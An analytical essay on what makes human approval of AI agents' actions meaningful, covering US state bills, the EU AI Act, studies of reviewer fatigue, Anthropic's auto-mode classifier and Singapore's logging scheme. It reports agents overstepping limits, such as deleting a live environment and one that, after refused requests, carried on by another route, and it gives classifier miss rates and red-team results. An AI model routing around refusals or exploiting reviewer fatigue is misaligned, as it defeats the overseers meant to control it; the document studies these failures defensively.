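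This is close to an approval gate, because the check comes before the decision and a failed check blocks the use of the output. However, the statute does not mention training or competence, and its evidence requirement is weak. The human may check the decision against the same data that went into the system's output or against other relevant information, such as personnel files, work product or witness interviews, so the employer can choose the system's own data.

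National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example in which software reads an employee's timecards and reports chronic absenteeism. A human reviewer then checks her file and finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer may not use the output. A reviewer who checked only the timecards would have seen that the absences were real and confirmed the software's conclusion.

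The bill was stricter when the state Senate first passed it. Employers then needed "independent verification", according to *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The office's announcement after the final vote, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), mentions "human oversight and verification" without the word "independent".

If an AI agent proposes to pay a forged invoice, a clerk who compares the payment with the invoice will find no discrepancy, because the payee, account number and amount all match. She needs a source that the forger did not write, such as the purchase order, the delivery note or the bank details the company already had on file. For high-impact actions, a statute on agents should require at least one source that neither the agent nor the sender of its input produced.

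Another gap is that the statute does not define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out. An employer that describes the score as one factor among several does not have to corroborate it or give notice. The statute partly compensates by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used a system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must show that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

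### The verbs in American bills

Many other American legislatures are writing similar provisions, and their wording varies widely. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) surveys "human-in-the-loop" bills, which keep a person somewhere in an automated process. Some require "oversight", "review", "meaningful review", "involvement" or "intervention", others forbid companies to rely "solely" on AI, and others make a human the "final" decision-maker. The bills also differ on whether the human takes part from the start or only hears appeals.

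Lawyers might treat these phrases as near synonyms, but each permits a different minimum.

| Wording | An example from Khan's survey | The least a company could do |
|---|---|---|
| "Human involvement" | Virginia's 2025 law on critical criminal justice decisions | Have a person take some part |
| Not "solely" relying on AI | Many state bills | Add one other consideration |
| "Review" | A Washington law under which a physician reviews algorithmic denials of healthcare benefits | Have the right person read the output |
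| "Oversight" | Various bills | Have someone watch the system, without approving individual decisions |
| A right to "reject, modify, and override" | Bills that put the worker in command of the system | Give the worker the power, whether or not she uses it |
| Independent investigation | A Washington bill on disciplining students | Gather evidence outside the system |
| A ban on the system's use | A 2025 Texas law on denying healthcare benefits | Have people decide without it |

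An approval rule needs wording that makes the action depend on a person's answer, such as "may not proceed until a person has approved it". If a legislature required only "oversight" of the accounts agent, a supervisor who glanced at a dashboard twice a day might satisfy the rule, and no payment would ever wait for approval. If it required "review" without a power to refuse, the reviewer could notice a mistaken payment but not stop it.

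Some bills that Khan describes exempt a business from disclosing that it used AI on a document, for instance in healthcare, if a human reviewed the document at all. Khan warns that "even a cursory review can become an escape clause". Other bills cover more than the reviewer's formal powers. An earlier version of a California bill on critical infrastructure would have prohibited performance metrics that might push workers into accepting a model's recommendations. Few provisions address such incentives, although a clerk whose bonus depends on paying invoices quickly is less free to refuse than her job description suggests.

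### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal rule on human oversight of AI, and it works differently from the rules above. It is mainly a design requirement. The provider of a high-risk AI system must build it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people who oversee it must be able, as appropriate to the circumstances, to do the following:

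- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

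A separate provision, Article 26, requires the deployer to give the task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The duty concerns what overseers are able to do, so a system can comply even if they never override anything. For example, the duty refers to automation bias, and a provider can make overseers aware of it by adding a warning to the screen and a chapter to the manual. That awareness does not necessarily make them check outputs more closely.

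Article 14 contains one real approval requirement. It applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Because the checks must be separate, the second person cannot simply countersign the first one's conclusion. EU or national law can waive the requirement if it is considered disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, the uses in which a false match could do the most harm. The requirement does not cover systems that only verify a person's claimed identity, such as a fingerprint door lock.

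None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Most office agents will remain outside Article 14 even then, because it covers only high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk mainly if its intended use is on a list that includes recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product. The list also includes evaluating individuals' creditworthiness, so if the wholesale company has its accounts agent assess sole traders for credit, it could come under Article 14 for that task. Paying suppliers, deleting files and writing to customers are not listed, so the agent's €42,000 mistake would still fall outside the article.

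Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. They object that Article 14, on oversight, relies mainly on human attention, but controlling an agent that acts faster than people can follow also requires technical infrastructure such as automated logging and anomaly detection. They want the technical standards for high-risk systems, which were running late when they wrote in May 2026, to settle how a deployer can meet the oversight duty when using an autonomous agent.

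### Five elements

These texts serve different purposes, but their requirements overlap enough to give a working definition. The table shows what each element would mean for a payment by the accounts agent.

| Element | Where it appears | What it means for a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | EU guidelines, both American definitions, Article 26 of the AI Act | The approver knows that a changed account number is a warning sign |
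| Information | EU guidelines, both American definitions | The approver sees the invoice, the order and the account on file, as well as the agent's summary |
| Time | None of the texts expressly | The approver can finish the comparison before the payment has to leave |
| Authority to refuse | EU guidelines, both American definitions, Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act | The approver can stop the payment without asking permission or risking a reprimand |
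| Actual consideration | EU guidelines, both American definitions, in effect the Uber ruling | The approver makes the comparison and would have refused a payment that failed it |

Surprisingly, a company planning its staffing will find no rule that reviewers must have enough time. A court could infer one, since nobody can "review and analyze" an output without time to read it. *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, by the lawyer Matthias Artzt and the AI researcher John deVadoss, argues that oversight is meaningful only if the responsible party has the "information, authority, and time" needed to stop or correct an action before it does harm, and that a theoretical capacity to intervene is not enough.

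The deployer can provide four of the elements, and an inspector can check for them beforehand. Actual consideration depends on the approver each time. It separates approval from rubber-stamping, because if she would have released the payment whatever the screen showed, her approval added nothing. The other four elements make consideration possible but don't guarantee it.

### Three approvers

The elements are easiest to judge by considering particular people. Suppose the company sends all 100 daily payments for approval and tries three different people as the approver.

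**A clerk who may not refuse.** This clerk has worked in accounts for twelve years, sees the invoice and the order side by side, and spends a minute on each payment. But the finance director has told her to release every payment because late ones upset suppliers. Although she may be the best qualified of the three clerks to spot a forged invoice, her involvement is not meaningful under the definitions in the EU guidelines, California's privacy rules and Colorado's statute, because she cannot change the outcome.

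The company can fix this cheaply by letting the clerk hold a payment she doubts until someone else decides, even if she cannot reject it permanently. This works only if the second person examines the payments she holds. If the director releases each one immediately, the hold only adds a delay. The clerk's formal powers also matter less than how others react when she uses them. A single angry conversation about a delayed delivery could stop her from objecting again.

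A manager approves the 100 payments between meetings in just over eight minutes, spending about five seconds on each. He is allowed to refuse any payment, knows the business and can open all the documents with one click. His authority and competence are beyond doubt under all three definitions, so a dispute would be about whether he considered the payments at all.

Five seconds can be enough for an approver to answer a narrow question, such as whether to allow a payment when the software has already matched the invoice with the order and shows only that the amount is ten times the usual one. It is too short to open the invoice, find the account number and compare it with the one on file. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who typically took about 16 seconds over a short description still approved more than half of the forbidden requests. A fixed legal minimum, such as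 thirty seconds per approval, would be easy to evade because an approver could leave the window open and read his mail. The law should instead require the deployer to show that an approver can carry out the stated checks in the time the workload allows. At one minute per payment, checking 100 payments takes an hour and forty minutes, which the company would have to set aside in an employee's workday.

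The person asked to approve an agent's action may be the user who wants the task finished. For example, a buyer in a purchasing department starts an agent in the morning because the paper supplier won't release a delivery until the company pays. When the approval request reaches her screen, she has the authority, time, training and all the documents she needs to review it, but she wants to press "approve" before reading any of them.

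None of the definitions clearly excludes a reviewer who set the agent's task and stands to gain from the result. They cover whether the reviewer can change the decision and considers the evidence, but not whether she has a stake in the outcome. Colorado's requirement that the reviewer not "default to the system output" comes closest, but her bias is towards the delivery, and the agent's output happens to agree with it. Many agent products rely on the user who set the task to approve the agent's actions, because she is the one at the keyboard.

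When the person who set the task also approves the action, her interest in it does no harm if only she bears the risk, as with her own holiday booking. It becomes a problem when the loss falls on the company or an outsider, as with a payment to a thief or a demand to a customer who owes nothing. Businesses have long dealt with this by separating duties, so that the person who orders goods does not also release the money. Similarly, someone other than the person who set the task should approve high-impact actions that can hurt others. A sole trader with no staff cannot comply, so very small firms would need an alternative, perhaps a waiting period or a check by the bank.

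### Decisions about people, and actions on everything else

Nearly all of these rules protect people who are the subject of a decision, such as borrowers, drivers or employees. An agent's dangerous actions often involve no such person. When Kiro reportedly deleted a live environment at Amazon, there was no individual whose case a reviewer could reconsider. If the accounts agent pays a forged invoice, the company loses money, but no person has been refused anything. A supplier that is a company has no rights under Article 22.

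The SCHUFA and Uber cases reached the courts because a loan applicant and a group of drivers knew a decision had gone against them and demanded an explanation. When an AI agent deletes a ledger, there is no such claimant. The deployer may be the only party that knows the deletion went ahead on a worthless approval, and it has little reason to disclose this. Enforcement of an approval requirement for such actions therefore can't depend on complaints, and a regulator would have to be able to inspect approvals that nobody has contested.

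The kind of action also affects what the approver should examine. To decide whether to dismiss a driver, the approver needs evidence about the driver, including the driver's own account. Before a deletion is run, the approver needs to know which system the command will reach, whether a tested backup exists and where the instruction came from. An approver trained to weigh evidence fairly about a person could miss all three. The phrase "all the relevant data" can be read to cover them, but a drafter would do better to name them.

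Laws on decisions about people mostly address wrongful refusals, such as a denied loan, which a later review can often correct. The usual danger with an agent is that it does something it should not. Reconsideration on request, as in Colorado, can reopen a credit account but cannot recover €42,000 from a thief. The human check therefore has to come before the action, when there may be no affected person to object and the reviewer may have only the agent's account of the facts.

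Some third parties fall between the two situations. The carpenter whose €9,000 invoice goes unpaid and the customer who receives a mistaken demand are individuals clearly affected by the agent's action, but neither Article 22 nor Colorado's statute reliably covers a late payment or a single letter. Artzt and deVadoss would attach legal duties to the choice to let an agent act without prior human review. They would also require review at clear thresholds, with a higher standard where jobs, housing, healthcare or finance are at stake. Their proposal would cover the deleted database, but would not by itself give the carpenter a person to contact.

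A right to contest every action in advance would be unworkable for an agent that sends 250 letters a day, and a debtor could use it to delay payment. The notice in California's employment law is a more modest model. An employer that primarily relied on a system must tell the employee so, state that a human corroborated the output, and name a human contact. A demand letter written by the accounts agent could likewise name a person with the power to withdraw it.

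## What happens to approval at high volume

None of the legal definitions of meaningful involvement limits how many decisions one person may review in a day. A clerk with the authority to refuse, the right documents and a quiet office can still approve a forged invoice because it is the 300th request that day and the other 299 were fine. Several studies from 2026 measure how people respond to repeated permission requests from AI agents. Most of them study programmers, so their figures apply only roughly to an accounts office.

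### Why attention falls

Suppose two of the accounts agent's 2,000 daily actions are harmful. It pays a forged invoice, and it demands payment from a customer who has already settled her debt. Under the broad list, both are among the 400 actions that go to a person, so one request in 200 is harmful. At three minutes a review, a clerk who never misses anything works ten hours for each harmful action she finds. Her other reviews only confirm that the agent was right, and someone who sees that result all day comes to expect it.

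The requests also look alike. The payment screen for the forged invoice has the same layout as the other ninety-nine, so after a week the clerk may approve it without reading the account number. Even if she reads it and suspects that the payment deserves a phone call, she may approve it without calling because forty requests are waiting and the supplier wants its money by noon.

Trust is harder to criticise, since an agent that has been right for six months deserves fewer checks than a new one. But that record mostly shows how often the agent misreads ordinary invoices, so the clerk can learn very little from it about how the agent will handle a new fraudulent one.

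Researchers noticed these effects in other kinds of automation decades ago. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is happening, so she is least prepared when she has to step in. Later researchers described automation bias, the over-reliance on a system's output that the EU's AI Act now mentions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that both apply to people who oversee agents, and that long use of agents weakens the skills needed for oversight. For example, a clerk who has stopped entering invoices herself would slowly forget what an unusual one looks like. Their position paper takes much of its evidence from other uses of automation and from early studies of coding agents.

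Hospitals ran into this problem when they installed software that warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of these alerts. They often had good reason, such as already knowing of the risk and monitoring the patient, so the override rates alone don't show how many warnings doctors wrongly ignored.

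### How people answer agents' requests

Software practitioners describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use coding agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that with three hours left to deliver his work, he was "not going to read anything."

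The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people probably overstate how careful they are. Still, their answers suggest that reviewers ration their attention rather than lose it altogether. 76.6 per cent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges, and 63.6 per cent said they do so when a request is unexpected. That would help the accounts clerk if the agent suddenly asked to export the customer list. It would help much less with a forged invoice, which looks like an ordinary payment.

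In an August 2026 experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through one scripted day of 18 actions. The user's tasks required eleven of them. The other seven were what Yan calls overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

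One group approved or refused each action. A model screened the actions for the second group, letting eight through and sending the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Group | Participants | Requests per person | Time spent on permissions | Overreach blocked |
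|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 142 s | 59.6% |
| Model screened first | 44 | 10.0 | 120 s | 53.9% |
| Wrote rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 129 s, including the rules | 39.6% |

The participants who wrote rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the assistant was already at work. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead. Participants had approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

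An overreaching action can be harmless. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which a traveller might welcome, and no participant stood to lose real money. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar for the earlier participants alone. But participants also approved some overreaching actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Their rules sent such an action back to them for a decision in 56 cases, and they approved it in 24.

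The experiment also suggests that fewer requests don't automatically mean better review. People who answered ten requests spent about twelve seconds on each, while those who answered eighteen spent about eight, but the two groups blocked no more overreach than each other. Fatigue can explain little of the failure at such low volumes, so some of it must come from how people judge a single request.

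Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test at higher volume. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding work in a practice environment. In each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

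Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the dangerous command. About 17 per cent refused it early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. Attention seems to have fallen by two-thirds within a session, though testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the rest. The early figure is perhaps more worrying, because even testers with few earlier requests approved about five in six dangerous commands.

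The testers had less reason to be careful than an employee would, because the practice environment was not theirs and nothing they approved could hurt them. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most approval requests with its own software. Still, a clearly dangerous command is easier to spot than a forged invoice, which is designed to look ordinary.

In many real cases, nobody reviews the agent's actions. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that had misused file access or had flaws that would allow it. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, users had let the agent's actions through automatically, often in what programmers call "YOLO mode" (for "you only live once"). In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the request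 did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a program called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the program contains.

These reports come mostly from complaints and security researchers, and a user who refuses a bad deletion has no reason to file one, so 105 out of 290 does not measure how often review fails. The split within the 105 is more useful, because a law that improved the wording of requests would not help users who had switched the requests off.

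### What an approval rate does not prove

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93 per cent. Anthropic concludes that many users approve reflexively, but concedes that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

The accounts agent's hypothetical day shows why the approval rate is weak evidence of how well a reviewer catches harmful actions. With two harmful actions among 400 requests, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5 per cent. A reviewer who catches 30 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly refuses nothing approves 99.85 per cent, and one who approves everything without reading it approves 100 per cent. Over a month of twenty working days, or 8,000 requests, the three would refuse 40, 12 and none. A clerk who refused one request in thirty at random would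 look stricter than the perfect reviewer but catch almost none of the harmful actions.

Anthropic's percentage also covers only the requests that users still receive. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off, and 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without a request. The percentage therefore partly excludes the people who find requests most tiresome.

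Salerno and colleagues also warn about software that learns from past decisions. A clerk who has approved forty payments to a supplier may trust the supplier, or she may have been in a hurry. Software that turns her approvals into a standing permission would treat both cases as consent.

The test with planted commands is much better evidence of careless approval than the 97 per cent figure, because the right answer to each planted command is known. Regulators could use planted cases in audits.

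### The accounts agent's day in numbers

Whether to require approval for many kinds of action or only a few depends on the share of harmful actions that reach a reviewer, *r*, and the share of those that reviewers catch, *c*. If agents attempt *H* harmful actions in a day, *H* × (1 − *r* × *c*) go through. Requiring approval for more kinds of action raises *r*, but it also lowers *c* if the extra work tires or hurries the reviewers.

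All the numbers for the accounts agent are invented. Under the broad list, both harmful actions reach a reviewer, but 400 reviews at three minutes each take 20 hours. The company can spare far less time than that, so its clerks rush and catch 30 per cent of the harmful actions. On an average day, 1.4 of the two go through. Under the narrow list, 40 reviews take two hours, and the clerks have time to catch 90 per cent of the harmful actions they see. Only 1.5 of the two reach them on average, because the list omits some actions that cause harm. They catch 1.35, and 0.65 go through.

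The narrow list lets through less than half as much harm and requires a tenth of the work. This result depends on the catch rates, as the variations below show.

| Invented assumption | Harmful actions that go through, broad list | Harmful actions that go through, narrow list |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 30% on the broad list, 90% on the narrow | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| The company hires enough reviewers to catch 80% on the broad list | 0.40 | 0.65 |
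| Volume makes no difference, and reviewers catch 60% on both | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| The narrow list is badly chosen, and only 0.5 harmful actions reach it | 1.40 | 1.55 |
| Reviewers perform like Anthropic's testers, 5% on the broad list and 17% on the narrow | 1.90 | 1.75 |

The narrow list includes 1.5 of the two harmful actions, so the broad list catches more unless reviewers of the narrow list catch at least a third more of the harmful actions they see. The case for short lists therefore depends on the claim that attention falls with volume. Anthropic's testers strongly support that claim, since they caught more than three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as they did after fifty requests. Yan's participants don't support it, though the difference between ten and eighteen requests is small. The bottom row is discouraging because it shows that, if real reviewers are as weak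 as Anthropic's testers, a legislature's choice between the lists changes the number of harmful actions caught by only 0.15 a day.

A company can also pay for proper review of the broad list, which takes 18 hours a day more than the narrow list and so costs an extra €540 a day at €30 an hour. If this achieves the 80 per cent catch rate, it prevents a further 0.25 harmful actions a day, at €2,160 each. The company would pay that to stop a mistaken payment of €42,000 but not to stop a wrongly worded letter, although the customer who receives the letter might want it to.

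*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer whose attention is assumed to fall with volume. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, until reliability reaches 20 per cent. When that number is 50, the least danger gets through if software sends the reviewer 72 per cent of actions. At that level, 22 per cent of dangerous actions go through, compared with 39 per cent if the reviewer gets every action.

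Turan states that the curve is an assumption, not a measurement of real people, and that real reviewers err even when fresh. The formula is still useful for the accounts agent. A single clerk with a capacity of 50 who handled all 400 requests would catch about 34 per cent on average, close to the 30 per cent assumed above. Under the same formula, eight clerks who handled 50 requests each would catch 100 per cent. In this model, the length of the list matters only because it affects each person's load.

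The law could limit how many approvals one person may give in a day. Mitchell and colleagues make the related proposal of rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. Nobody has measured the right limit for accounts clerks, and it would surely differ between comparing two amounts and reading a letter. A company could also evade the limit by recording one person's approvals under several names. Even so, a regulator can check a daily limit more easily than a requirement that reviewers have "enough time".

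### Sorting, rewording and grouping requests

The company could sort the 400 actions into tiers rather than review each one or ignore 360 of them. It would use the tools that make a few kinds of review quick. In this hypothetical arrangement, the 40 actions on the narrow list still get a full review.

| Actions | Treatment | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 on the narrow list | A person reviews each one for three minutes | 120 min |
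| 88 smaller payments | A person reads one finished list, at 15 seconds a line | 22 min |
| 15 edits to amounts owed | A person reviews each one for three minutes | 45 min |
| 235 routine letters | Software compares the sum claimed with the ledger and sends ten mismatches to a person | 30 min |
| 22 deletions with a backup | No advance review | 0 min |

This takes 217 minutes (about 3.6 hours), compared with 20 hours for the broad list. It lets through less harm than the narrow list as long as the extra hour and a half of review does not make the clerks careless with the forty serious requests. They could reduce that risk by reviewing the serious requests first in the morning.

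Sorting actions into tiers gives part of the decision to whoever does the sorting, and people sort differently. Turan gave the same 125 coding-agent actions to three simulated reviewers, each a language model instructed to play a character. The pragmatic reviewer classified 87 as safe, and the cautious one 45. Language models are a poor substitute for human reviewers, but a company's finance director and its lawyer might well disagree as widely about 235 letters.

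Clearer requests reduce mistaken approvals but don't eliminate them. With the best screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, reviewers still approved about one in four forbidden requests. In Yan's experiment, every group saw a plain description with the recipient, amount or data involved, yet participants who reviewed every action approved 40 per cent of the overreaching actions.

Added information can go unread. Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that 42.1 per cent sometimes cut short or skip the agent's explanation of its reasoning, because of lack of time, tiredness or too much text. They suggest that requests should show whether the user can undo the action and how. For a payment, the useful line is probably the one that differs from last time, such as "this account number is new". Mitchell and colleagues also recommend deliberate friction at important points. For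 example, before releasing money to a new account, the clerk might have to type in the number that the supplier read to her over the phone. That takes minutes, so it only makes sense for the handful of requests each week where an account has changed.

A user can approve more than a list of payments at once if the software can hold back the effects of an agent's work. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, does this by keeping the agent's changes apart from the user's real files, while the agent works as if they had taken place. After each command, the agent receives a summary of what changed and can go back to an earlier state. When the task ends, the user sees the net result and accepts or rejects it. YoloFS still prompts the user for approval before the agent opens a sensitive file, because nobody can undo a leak.

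Zhong and colleagues tested a system that holds an agent's changes for the user to review, using eleven tasks with hidden side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the job, but they remained on hold for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 per cent of the time, as often as without the system, and interrupted users less.

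Eleven tasks are too few to establish a success rate, and in the three that the agent missed, safety depended on a person reading the final summary. The evaluation tested only whether YoloFS kept the changes on hold, so it does not show whether tired users would notice them. The accounts agent could work in a similar way on the company's own records, with a clerk reviewing the day's net changes at four o'clock. Payments and letters could wait in the same queue, but a file system cannot recall them once they leave the company.

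There is some evidence that people engage more with one large decision than with many small ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes but only 3 per cent of individual requests. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a programmer may reject a plan for being clumsy rather than dangerous, but it does show that users still refuse some of what the agent proposes.

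### Software that reviews first

With automated screening, people no longer see most requests. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues found no product that used risk to choose which requests to show, but products have since changed. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, and it is the built-in default on every plan from release 2.1.283.

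Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. Tools that cannot change anything run freely. Edits inside the project folder also run, because programmers can review and reverse them. Everything else, including commands and data transfers, goes to a classifier, a second AI model that checks the action against a set of rules and the user's request. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. The software stops and hands over to a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

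The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, it took a request to "clean up" some proposed changes as permission to overwrite their history.

If those two rates held for the accounts agent, the classifier would hold for review about eight harmless actions a day and 1.66 of the two harmful ones. The clerk would then review about ten requests, which takes half an hour, and one in six would be harmful instead of one in 200. If the clerk caught 90 per cent of the harmful requests, 0.5 harmful actions a day would go through, compared with 0.65 under the narrow list.

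The rates probably would not hold for the accounts agent. Anthropic measured them on programmers' work and on a small set of mistakes, none of which involved a forged invoice. Its classifier also receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the material the agent has read, which here includes the invoices, so that instructions hidden in it cannot influence the classifier. If the agent reads €420.00 as €42,000, the classifier receives an instruction to pay invoices and a large payment to a known supplier, with no sign of the mistake. An ordinary program that compares the payment with the purchase order would catch the mistake whenever an order exists, and it would cost much less to run.

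The comparison with people is the strongest argument for screening. Anthropic tested paid reviewers on 1,053 dangerous commands, and auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent, including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only six that the classifier had allowed, so having a person check everything after it would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is easier to question, because people chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic also brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, to attack the classifier. After improvements, the classifier still missed 7 per cent of the attacks that testers had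 written to defeat it. Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A block also protects less than it seems to if the agent can reach the same result another way. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on in a different way. He could not tell whether it had respected his refusals. Similarly, an accounts clerk might refuse a payment to a supplier's new account, and the agent might then change the account on file and include the supplier in the next payment run. A refusal should therefore apply to the result, in this case money reaching that account, until a person lifts it. Software can enforce this more easily for an account number than for a vague aim.

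People who want a harmful action to succeed can exploit both tired reviewers and automated screens, so catch rates measured on honest mistakes do not fully apply to deliberate attempts.

### Whether screened actions count as approved

Suppose a statute requires a person to approve every payment above €10,000, and a company's classifier lets a €12,000 payment through without asking anyone. Anthropic accurately describes its classifier as "acting as a substitute for a human approver", so a decision by such a classifier is not approval by a person. On the ordinary meaning of the words, the company has broken the rule.

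The finance director cannot check beforehand what the classifier will allow, and that may change with the next version of the model. This weakens the argument the company's lawyers could make that a person did approve, because she gave standing permission for whatever passes when she chose the classifier and its settings. The argument is weaker still where auto mode is the default, since she may never have chosen it.

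A better argument is that screening determines which actions count as high-impact. Under an open standard, someone has to sort 2,000 actions a day, and a classifier may do it more consistently than a busy supervisor. The company would be responsible for the classifier's mistakes, just as it would for an employee's. If the classifier let through a payment that a court later considered high-impact, the company could not use the classifier's decision as a defense.

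If software stops 89 per cent of dangerous commands and people stop 14, a legislature that requires human approval for a fixed list of actions may protect the public less than one that accepts software. That depends on whether the approver has information that the classifier lacks. If she has only the same information, she probably adds little, as the six extra catches suggest. But an approver who can ring the supplier, or who remembers that the customer paid last month, can check facts that the classifier can't, and the law should require her to do so.

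The sensible approach is to have a classifier screen every action and also require human approval for actions on the list. The classifier's refusals should stand unless a person overrules them. The rule should forbid the company from recording the classifier's decisions as human approvals. This distinction already matters under Article 22 of the GDPR, because closing a sole trader's credit account based only on the classifier's output is very probably a solely automated decision.

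## How a regulator could check that approval is real

A company whose clerks approve 400 requests a day without reading them can keep the same files as a company whose clerks check each one. An inspector looking a year later needs evidence that distinguishes the two. A law could require logs, override rates, response times, tests with planted faults, limits on each reviewer's workload, and audits.

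### Logs of who approved what

For a €12,000 payment, a useful log entry records the clerk who approved it, the time, the payee, the account and the amount, along with a copy of what her screen displayed. An inspector can use the entry to establish who approved the payment, but it doesn't prove that she read the screen. The EU's AI Act will require this kind of log for one use, remote biometric identification, where systems must be able to record who verified each match.

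The most detailed proposal for agents comes from Singapore. On 3 July 2026 its central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), written with banks and technology firms. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes how it works. Software pauses each action an agent proposes, matches the agent to a register, and compares the action with the institution's rulebook, which can combine company policy, regulation and the customer's own instructions. The outcome is deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. Fintech News Singapore explains that "observe" means the action goes ahead and the software flags it for monitoring. A log that accepts only additions, and that reveals tampering, records the proposed action, the rules applied and the outcome.

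Under such a scheme, the accounts agent's €4,200 payment to the paper supplier might be made automatically, while the €12,000 payment would go to a clerk. An inspector could count how many actions had each outcome. An approval law should not accept "observe" as approval, because with that outcome the money is sent before anyone reviews the payment.

SAFR is not binding, and it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). However, MAS set expectations on 7 October 2026 in guidelines on AI risk, which include human oversight among the controls. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that the guidelines apply in phases from October 2027 to October 2028, and that MAS will consult in 2027 on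 what further guidance is needed for agents.

A company can falsify a log without editing it. Three clerks can share one login, or the software can leave out actions that nobody approved. In a tamper-evident log, each entry usually contains a fingerprint of the previous one, which reveals later changes but not entries that were false from the start. The inspector's best check is to compare the log with a record that the company doesn't control. Every payment above €10,000 on the bank's statement should have an earlier matching approval in the log. Letters and deletions have no such outside record, so gaps in their logs are harder to find.

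Honest firms will struggle mostly with storing records and with old software. A record of what each screen displayed includes customers' data, which data protection law may require the company to delete. Older agents may not produce records. SAFR offers a gateway that intercepts these agents' calls to other systems, so firms do not have to rebuild the agents.

### Override rates and response times

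IMDA added two measurements to its framework in version 1.5, after feedback from more than sixty companies. It says organisations should track the human override rate, since a low rate "may signal rubber-stamping behaviours", and how long reviewers take, since a short time may signal automation bias or fatigue. IMDA also suggests using data analysis to find "outlier" reviewers whose decisions differ markedly from the norm.

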